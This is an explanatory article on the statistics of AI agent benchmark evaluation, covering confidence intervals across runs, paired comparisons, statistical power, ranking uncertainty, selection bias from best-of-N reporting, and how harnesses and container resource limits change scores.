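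A beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each combination of agent and task its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution around the prediction. A parameter, often written κ, sets how closely these chances cluster around the prediction. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML 2026), Buran and Čadek fitted such a model to results from a mathematics contest and from Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents. It fitted both sets of results much better than the binomial model did. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems find security flaws, also found that the beta-binomial model fitted better.

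The extra variation can arise even when trials don't affect each other. Nguyen and Fithian explain that an agent may do better or worse on a particular task than its overall ability and the task's difficulty would predict. The standard procedure avoids this problem because it uses the observed differences between tasks instead of predicting them from a model. The beta-binomial correction is for evaluators who use a model, perhaps to combine many agents' results or to estimate outcomes they haven't measured.

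Zhou and colleagues use a beta distribution with parameters α and β to describe how each model's chance of success varies across problems. The chance that k trials of a problem all succeed (pass^k) is then the product of (α + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. If both parameters are 0.2, most problems are either nearly always or nearly never solved. Pass@1 is then 50% and pass^3 is 39%, far above the 12.5% expected if every problem had a 50% chance of success. The formula also gives values for more trials than anyone ran, but these depend on how well the beta distribution describes the variation across problems.

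### Why the spread of three runs isn't a 95% interval

Many papers report an agent's mean score over three runs ± the standard deviation. In the study by Hu and colleagues, for example, MiniMax-M3 scored 75.2% ± 3.3 over three runs of 200 tasks. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, so this range is not a confidence interval for the mean, although it looks like one. The uncertainty of the mean is the standard error, 3.3/√3, or 1.9 points.

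Multiplying this by 1.96 isn't enough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the three scores happen to be close together, the interval will be too narrow. The t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The 95% interval for MiniMax-M3 is therefore ± 8.3 points, two and a half times as wide as the ± 3.3.

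If run scores follow a bell curve, the mean ± one standard deviation of three runs contains the agent's average score on those tasks about 77% of the time. Widening the interval to ± 1.96 standard errors raises this only to 81%.

Even the correct t interval covers only run noise, because all three runs use the same tasks. It also discards information about run noise by reducing 600 trials to three totals. If the trials are independent, run noise contributes at most ± 3.5 points to the mean of three runs with this score and number of tasks. If the tasks are also independent draws, run noise and task noise together contribute at most ± 6.0 points. Applying the standard procedure to the 200 task averages would therefore give an interval that covers both kinds of noise and is narrower than ± 8.3 points.

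## When does a difference between two agents mean something, and how many runs does it take to tell?

A difference between two agents' scores means something if it is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The most precise way to check is to compare the agents task by task, which cancels much of the noise from differences between tasks. With one run per agent on 500 tasks, a lead usually has to be 3 or 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. Repeated runs on the same tasks can reveal smaller leads, but it takes about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

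### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Readers often call two agents tied if their intervals overlap. Suppose agent A solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and agent B solves 365 (73%), with one trial per task. Their 95% intervals, 66.0% to 74.0% and 69.1% to 76.9%, overlap. They would stop overlapping only if the gap between the two scores grew to about 8 percentage points.

This test is too strict because it adds the two margins, and independent errors rarely push both scores off by their full margins in opposite directions. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, √(2.05² + 1.99²), or 2.9 points, so the interval for B's lead is 3 ± 5.6 points.

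This interval is still wider than it needs to be because it doesn't account for both agents attempting the same tasks. *TraceDance* (2026) compares nine models on 107 benchmarks built from records of real agent use. Claude Opus 4.8's interval runs from 28.7% to 38.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 24.8% to 34.0%, so more than half of each interval overlaps the other. Yet the interval for Claude's 4.2-point lead runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, entirely above zero.

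### Comparing the agents task by task

The two scores alone don't show how often the agents got different results on the same task. Suppose the 500 tasks divide up like this:

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 320 | 30 |
| A fails | 45 | 105 |

In a paired comparison, each task gets a value of 1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A solves it and 0 if both or neither solve it. The average is (45 − 30)/500, or 3 points. The variance of the values is 75/500 − 0.03², or 0.149, which gives a standard error of √(0.149/500), or 1.7 points. The interval for B's lead is now 3 ± 3.4 points.

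The confidence interval from the paired comparison still includes zero, so these results don't show which agent is better. But an unpaired comparison would need about 2.7 times as many tasks to get an interval this narrow.

The gain comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two agents succeed and fail on the same tasks:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Here the variance of the difference is 0.210 + 0.197 − 2 × 0.129 = 0.149. If the agents' results were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and pairing wouldn't reduce the variance. Miller expects results to be positively correlated even for unrelated models and calls the paired comparison a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing requires the results for each task, or at least the correlation between the two agents' results, so Miller asks developers to publish pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations.

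When each agent attempts a task several times, the value for that task is the difference between the two agents' average scores on it. The standard procedure for a single score, including any correction for related tasks, then applies to these values.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If the agents were equally good, A would be as likely as B to have solved each of these 75 tasks. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives (45 − 30)/√75, or 1.73. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good agents, is 0.08. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

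An exact version, the sign test, calculates how often 75 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 45 to 30, which gives a p-value of 0.11. This version is safer when few tasks separate the agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), a record of coding-agent experiments, reports that one configuration solved 44 of 70 tasks and the reference configuration solved 37. The first solved 10 tasks that the reference failed, and the reference solved 3 that the first failed, so the p-value is 0.09. If two agents differ on five tasks and the same agent solves all five, the p-value is still 0.06.

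### How noisy comparisons usually are

Wang calculated paired standard errors for all pairs of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Among pairs with similar scores, the standard error of the difference was close to that of a single model's score on most benchmarks, because pairing removes roughly as much noise as the second model adds.

This gives a quick check for published scores based on one trial per task, even when nobody has released per-task results. A lead has to exceed 1.96 times the standard error of one score, which is about 4 points for scores around 70% on 500 tasks and about 10 points for scores around 60% on an 89-task benchmark like Terminal-Bench 2.0.

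Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which two agents have the same chance of success on each task, and run noise makes up half the variance of a single trial (an ICC of 0.5). Subtracting one agent's results from the other's removes the task noise but leaves both agents' run noise. Each agent's run noise is half the variance of its score, so the difference has the same variance as one agent's score.

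Two results on SWE-bench Verified from a system called SWE-Fixer didn't fit the rule. Wang attributes this to a deterministic filter in the system. Wang didn't correct for related tasks.

### Why repeated runs help comparisons more than scores

Wang found that run noise is usually larger than task noise in paired comparisons, because pairing cancels the task difficulty that the agents share. Repeating runs can therefore narrow the interval for a difference much more than the interval for a single score.

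Suppose that run noise accounts for 0.06 of the single-trial variance of both A and B in the example. The 95% intervals would then be:

| Trials per task | A's own score | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.0 points | ± 3.4 points |
| 5 | ± 3.5 points | ± 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | ± 3.4 points | ± 1.5 points |

Five runs hardly improve the estimate of A's score, but they would make a 3-point lead significant if it held up.

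The gain can be larger for closely related models. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. In the paired comparison, the standard error from task noise was about a sixth of that from run noise. The difference between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one trial per task, and 3.5 after averaging five successive versions from each. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

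On CRUXEval, another coding test, run noise was larger than task noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each true/false question correctly. Enough runs will show that the second is better, although both would score 100% if they answered each question many times and submitted the majority answer. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

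### Statistical power and the number of runs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose two agents' true average scores on the same tasks differ by Δ points, each agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and we run each agent n times. The difference between their observed averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

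For the result to be significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would miss the threshold half of the time. For an 80% chance of passing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many runs each agent needs.

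| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power to 95% would increase the number of runs for a 2-point difference from nine to 15. The smallest entries also assume that the evaluator already knows σ, because they can't estimate it from one run and can estimate it only very poorly from two.

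The table covers only run noise on a fixed list of tasks. With 36 runs per agent, or 18,000 trials each, a team could probably show that one agent is 1 point better on these 500 tasks. But no number of runs could establish a 1-point advantage on similar tasks in general if, as in the earlier example, task noise alone leaves an interval of ± 1.5 points.

To plan for that broader claim, an evaluator can use the paired standard error, which includes both kinds of noise. For 80% power, the true difference again has to be 2.80 standard errors, which in the example is 4.8 points with one run per agent and 2.9 points with five.

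Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the same approximation for their flight-delay task. They found that detecting the largest difference between two agents would take 39 runs per agent with GLM-5.3 and 113 with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. These numbers are higher than most in the table because the differences were small compared with the noise, at 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. But each run is a single trial, so 113 runs involve far fewer trials than the 4,500 in nine runs of SWE-bench Verified. These run estimates are probably too low, because the researchers picked the largest differences after seeing the results, and differences picked this way tend to be exaggerated.

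A study with low power also exaggerates the differences it does find. With one run per agent and a σ of 1.5 points, a difference has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true difference is 1 point, any significant result will be more than four times the true size.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two agents are equal. In one of Nguyen's experiments, a small coding agent attempted 231 tasks four times each under five prompt formats, for a total of 4,620 trials. Nguyen detected no difference between the standard format and the other four, but the confidence intervals, adjusted for the four comparisons, included a drop of 5.1 points with one format and a gain of 3.5 points with another.

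### More tasks or more runs?

As with a single score, spreading a fixed number of trials over more tasks makes the comparison more precise. If A and B each run 500 trials, the interval for the difference is ± 3.4 points with 500 tasks attempted once and ± 4.5 points with 100 tasks attempted five times. An evaluator should normally run every available task once before repeating any, unless measuring run noise is a goal.

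Repeating trials is more worthwhile when the evaluator has to create new tasks. If a new task costs as much as 20 trials, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives about three trials per task as the best number for measuring A's score alone. For comparing A with B, the best number rises to about six per agent because run noise makes up much more of the variance, which outweighs the need for two trials per repetition. The exact number matters little. On their own benchmark, Zhou and colleagues calculated that five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

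Evaluators can also give some tasks more trials than others. The classical method, Neyman allocation, makes each task's number of trials proportional to the standard deviation of its results. A task that the agent solves half the time would get more than twice as many trials as one it solves 95% of the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) explains that nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, and that estimating them uses part of the budget.

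Repeating only the tasks with uncertain results can save a lot when there are few of them. On one set of 128 tasks, Nguyen's unchanged agent failed 83 in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so all the observed variation between runs came from the other 35. Repeating only those 35 would save most of the cost, provided the other 93 still count in the score. Removing tasks from the score after seeing their results is a serious error. Nguyen simulated a rule for approving changes to an agent. When tasks were interchangeable, the rule approved a change with no effect less than 2% of the time. When the simulated evaluator dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rule approved such a change 32% to 41% of the time.

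Some evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks would usually lead to the same decision as the full benchmark about which of two agents scored higher. The target allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in each direction and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. Meeting it required 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of app use, 25% on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark's decision could itself be wrong, however, because even a one-task lead counted as a decision.

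### Comparing many agents

A comparison of ten agents involves 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two of the pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

Holm's correction limits the chance of making one or more such false findings to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If it is, the evaluator checks the next p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons left, and continues until a p-value is not below its threshold. With 45 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0011.

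The correction for multiple comparisons should depend on the claim. Someone who decided in advance to compare two particular agents can use the ordinary paired interval, however many other agents are on the leaderboard. Someone who claims that one agent is the best of ten has to correct for all the comparisons behind that claim.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares all 45 pairs of the top ten SWE-bench Verified entries. The analysis gave each of the 12 code repositories equal weight and required a lead of at least 2 points. With ordinary 95% intervals, five pairs had a clear winner, one depended on the weighting and 39 were unresolved. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 comparisons at once, every interval included zero.

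This standard is demanding because equal weights give a few tasks from small repositories a large influence, and any lead under 2 points counts as unresolved however precisely it is measured. But scores at the top of the leaderboard are very close. Two of the leading entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Zhou and colleagues found much the same when they studied models writing single programs. Paired comparisons couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

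### Uncertain ranks

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each agent a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds these ranges from paired tests with Holm's correction. An agent's best rank is one plus the number of agents that are significantly better, and its worst rank is the total number of agents minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if a leaderboard has ten agents, and one is significantly better than a given agent and six are significantly worse, that agent's range is second to fourth.

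A 95% guarantee can apply to each agent's range separately or to all the ranges together. A separate guarantee is enough for a reader interested in one agent, but a claim about the whole ranking needs a joint guarantee, which makes the ranges wider. Evaluators can also test whether a lead exceeds a chosen margin, such as 2 points, so that they don't rank one agent above another because of a precisely measured but trivial lead.

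The ranges depend heavily on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and prompt as independent, the models had clearly separate ranks. When they treated the subjects as the sample, which allows conclusions about new subjects, many ranges overlapped and three models could each have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses.

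In *TraceDance*, the resampled ranks form three groups. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples, the next four models had ranges within ranks 2 to 5, and the last four had ranges within ranks 6 to 9. Neighbours within a group didn't differ significantly. A buyer could reasonably choose Claude for its score, but price or speed would be a better basis for choosing among the next four.

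### The bias from picking the best result

The best score from several runs is, on average, higher than the agent's true mean. If run scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected gap is 1.3 points for the best of three runs, 1.7 for the best of five and 2.3 for the best of ten. A developer who reports the best of five runs for a new agent and a single run for the old one would therefore show an average improvement of 1.7 points even if the agents were identical. The average of all the runs doesn't have this bias.

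Trying several versions of an agent and keeping the one with the highest score causes the same problem, even if each version runs only once. Nguyen documented three attempts to improve a small coding agent this way. In each attempt, several versions and the unchanged agent ran twice on the same 48 tasks, and then the leading version and the unchanged agent were compared on new tasks.

| Attempt | Versions tried | Lead on the first 48 tasks | Lead on new tasks |
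|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 point | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | 5.2 points | 4.10 points |

Nguyen estimates that the best of five versions would lead the unchanged agent by 2.4 points on average even if none of the changes had any effect. Ranking the versions reliably would have taken about 830 trials per version instead of 96. Nguyen concludes that a small first round is useful for finding broken versions, but only a test on new tasks can measure an improvement.

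The third version led by 4.10 points, 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run noise, so it was very probably better on those 128 tasks. But the gain was uneven across code repositories. A test that treated the 19 repositories as the sample gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance, so the improvement remained unconfirmed.

Reporting the best of several attempts is legitimate when the product also selects the best attempt for its users. If a product makes three attempts at each job and keeps the one that passes the product's own tests, the three attempts and the selection count as one trial. The evaluator has to repeat that whole procedure to measure its noise, and the selection can't use the hidden tests that determine the score.

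## How much do the harness and the machine change the score?

Switching the same model between two well-built harnesses usually changes its score by a few points, but some combinations of model and harness score 20 or 30 points below others. The machine that runs the tasks can also change the score, by 6 points in one experiment. A confidence interval calculated from runs with one harness on one machine doesn't account for these shifts.

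### What a harness fixes

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran three widely used coding harnesses with the same models and recorded how the harnesses differed. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 16,600 tokens | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
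| Tools | Shell and file tools | Shell only | Shell, file and search tools |
| When the history gets too long | Compacts it | Ends the trial | Compacts it |

Harnesses also handle errors differently. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenHands stops a trial when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This ended 55 trials, and in 48 of them the model, Kimi K3, had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. The shell in PI, a minimal harness, has no default time limit, so 34 trials got stuck on a command that never finished. PI also ends a trial when a response reaches the length limit, whereas openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 trials this way, and 48 of them later earned some credit.

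The score also depends on the time limit and on how the grader treats trials that reach it. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) stopped each trial after 20 minutes and graded whatever changes the agent had made by then. With Claude Opus 4.8 in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies, 32 of 160 trials reached the limit, and 11 of those passed. Counting all 32 as failures, as an earlier plan for the study specified, would have lowered the score from 50% to 43%.

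An update can change any of these settings without changing the harness's name. It might reword the prompt, remove a tool, compact the history sooner, retry failed requests less often or shorten a time limit. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that one updated itself without any action by the user. Even a single release may treat models differently. OpenCode, for example, chooses its system prompt based on the model's name.

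Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate didn't improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. With 50 tasks, single runs of two releases would have to differ by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, so smaller gains and losses could have gone unnoticed.

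### Large gaps in published scores

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that the harness often affects scores on long tasks more than the choice between leading models does. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The top six models in SEAL were 4.9 points apart.

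Both of Claude's scores come from a leaderboard page by Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, a 9.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so other settings may also have differed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe this kind of evidence as observational.

The research organisation Epoch AI reported that changing the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, found a larger gap on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one. Researchers who were automatically improving a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, which shows what tuning can achieve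 but not how much ordinary harnesses differ.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to the choice of harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found published SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though that range covers two models.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models in three harnesses, running each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first harness had no compaction, retries or checks. The second added compaction and retries, and the third added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Moving from the first harness to the third raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the models in any one harness were within 5 points of each other. On average, the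 variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

The harness effect is larger than run noise can plausibly explain. But the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses, because the three models had nearly equal leaderboard scores and one harness was deliberately bare. With run noise of the size that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, three identical models would have differed about as much as these did. The six reversals in model order that Zhang, Xu and colleagues count are therefore weak evidence that the harness changes the ranking.

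### Comparing a harness change with a plain re-run

Liu and Han re-ran unchanged setups to separate harness effects from run noise. They tested seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on about 445 others. In the median comparison on the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as re-running an unchanged setup, while switching models changed 26%.

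The larger set allowed twelve comparisons, one for each pair of harnesses with each of the four models. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference in score lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code scored an average of 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

A single run can easily mislead, as happened with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a significant difference even after Holm's correction (p = 0.024), and a team that had made only this run would have reported a harness effect. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

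Other experiments also found small effects on success:

- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.
- Arjmandi compared harnesses from the models' own developers with deepagents on 80 private tasks. The developer's harness trailed by 1.25 points with Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5) and led by 1.25 points with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to 6.9).
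- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the harness shifted the success rate by at most 8 points, although the number of tokens differed 40-fold.
- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

The last result and the ratio of 7.8 in favour of the harness can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. Eight models of widely varying ability will differ more than three selected for having similar scores. We therefore cannot tell from any single ratio whether the harness or the model matters more.

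Arjmandi's intervals are also too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han calculate that running each harness once on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, but that with 45 tasks, no difference of any size would be detected that reliably.

### When the best harness depends on the model

A harness can have an average effect close to zero because it helps some models and hurts others. Li and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added two combinations of a model with its developer's own harness. The table shows results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one scored trial per task.

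| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. The 8-point lead could easily be chance on 63 tasks. The 38-point swing between the two harnesses is harder to attribute to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 62 points even ignoring the precision gained from using the same tasks. But the swing is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of many possible contrasts.

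Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines it as the part of a model-harness combination's average score that the model's average and the harness's average don't explain. Claude and GPT average 49.2% across the OpenHands and PI harnesses. Claude's average is 5.6 points below that and OpenHands' average is 4.0 points above it, so without an interaction Claude would score 47.6% in OpenHands. It scored 57.1%, so the interaction is 9.5 points.

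Liu and Han also found interactions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23). They suspect that OpenCode did badly with Qwen because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. OpenCode ended 34 trials this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 of 146 trials, which supports this explanation, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

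Sometimes a model tries to use tools that the harness doesn't have. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, once each. For nine models, the scores in the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1% in OpenCode and 25.9% in Goose. In the inspected trials, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, nearly all to read a file. Other models read the files through the shell.

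The best harness can also depend on the task. In *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted each task four times. On 45 software-repair tasks, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% in OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with very long inputs, the same model scored 21.0% in OpenCode and 87.0% in Codex CLI. Arjmandi's average difference between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 was near zero, but Anthropic's harness trailed by 9 points on repository tasks and led by 24 points on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation on new tasks.

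A large gap may also come from how researchers connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Before attributing a very low score to the harness itself, an evaluator should check whether the trials ended normally and produced output the grader could read.

### Memory limits and crashes

Agent benchmarks usually run each trial in a container, an isolated environment that shares a computer with others. Two settings control the container's resources. The guaranteed allocation is the memory and processing power that the computer reserves for the container, and the kill limit is the amount above which the computer shuts the container down. With 2 GB of memory guaranteed, a brief rise to 3 GB ends the trial if the kill limit is also 2 GB, but not if it is 6 GB.

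Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that as many as 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks failed because of container errors when the company gave each container exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends for its task. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. The scores also didn't match the official leaderboard, whose computing provider allowed containers to exceed the recommended amounts temporarily.

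Anthropic then tested the same Claude model, in the same harness and on the same tasks, with six resource settings, ranging from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% at the strictest to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to no limit (p < 0.01).

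Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway, so the change in score was within noise (p = 0.40), although this doesn't rule out a real gain of a point or two.

Beyond that point, the extra resources also made some tasks easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points, so more than half of the increase must have had another cause, even if every avoided error had become a success. Anthropic attributes the increase to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

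In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some LLMs start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others program the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one LLM over another, so the machine can affect the ranking even when every LLM runs on the same one.

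Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a kill limit, with a gap wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough to keep changes in the score within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. On 227 tasks with ten trials each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. If scores varied between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the 95% interval for this difference would be about ± 1.4 to ± 2.0 points. The increase could therefore be due to chance, although the score rose with each increase in memory.

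Other features of the environment can affect scores more than memory does. When Liu and Han first ran their DeepSeek and Qwen agents with internet access, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. They passed 96% of those trials, compared with 71% of the trials in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked access. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 trials failed because two of the harnesses used a different copy of the program Node from the grader's. Anthropic's staff also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but the staff haven't measured this.

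### How 1 to 2 points compares with 89 tasks

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the setups are documented and match. It says that simple binomial intervals "already span 1-2 percentage points" and that machine effects add to this. It is right about the machine effects, but 1-2 points greatly understates the binomial uncertainty for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks.

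For a score near 60%, narrowing a single run's margin of error from ± 10 points to ± 2 would take about 2,300 trials, or 26 runs of the whole benchmark, even if repeated trials counted as new tasks. Repeating a task is not equivalent to adding a new one, so even unlimited runs would leave about ± 8 points of task noise, by the earlier estimate for this benchmark. A 3-point gap between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, even if both used identical machines.

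The machine accounts for a larger share of the error once evaluators have reduced the other noise. A paired comparison with many runs might have an interval of ± 2 points for the difference between two agents on these 89 tasks. If one agent ran with strict limits and the other with none, the 6-point shift would be three times that margin.

### Why the interval leaves these shifts out

If every trial uses the same harness and machine, the data contain no variation from either, so the standard error can't include it.

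In the earlier example, 350 successes on 500 tasks gave a standard error of 2.05 points and an interval of ± 4.0. If the model's score also varied across reasonable harnesses with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard error would be √(2.05² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and the interval would be ± 7.1. With 50,000 tasks, the ordinary interval would shrink to ± 0.4 points, but the interval that includes harness variation would still be ± 5.9.

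To estimate those 3 points, the evaluator has to run several harnesses, and two or three give only a rough estimate. The available harnesses also aren't a random sample of any population. It is usually more honest to name the harness and the machine's settings and limit the claim to them than to calculate an interval for harnesses in general.

Comparing two models in the same harness removes any shift that affects both equally, but not an interaction, where the harness affects one model more than the other. If Claude and GPT both run in PI, even a very precise interval for the gap between their scores applies only to PI.

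### One standard harness or each model's best?

Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. Customising the harness for each model makes direct comparisons difficult and risks fitting the harness to the benchmark. But to find out what the most capable systems can do, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a standard harness as one valid approach, but object that its design will suit some models better than others. They propose running every model in several harnesses and reporting how the results vary. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra support this objection, because one model scores higher in OpenHands and the other in PI.

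Using each model's best harness requires finding it first, and the developer's own harness may not be it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but that Codex was never the best for GPT. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default harnesses. Trying seven harnesses and reporting the highest score also biases the result upward, just as reporting the best of several runs does.

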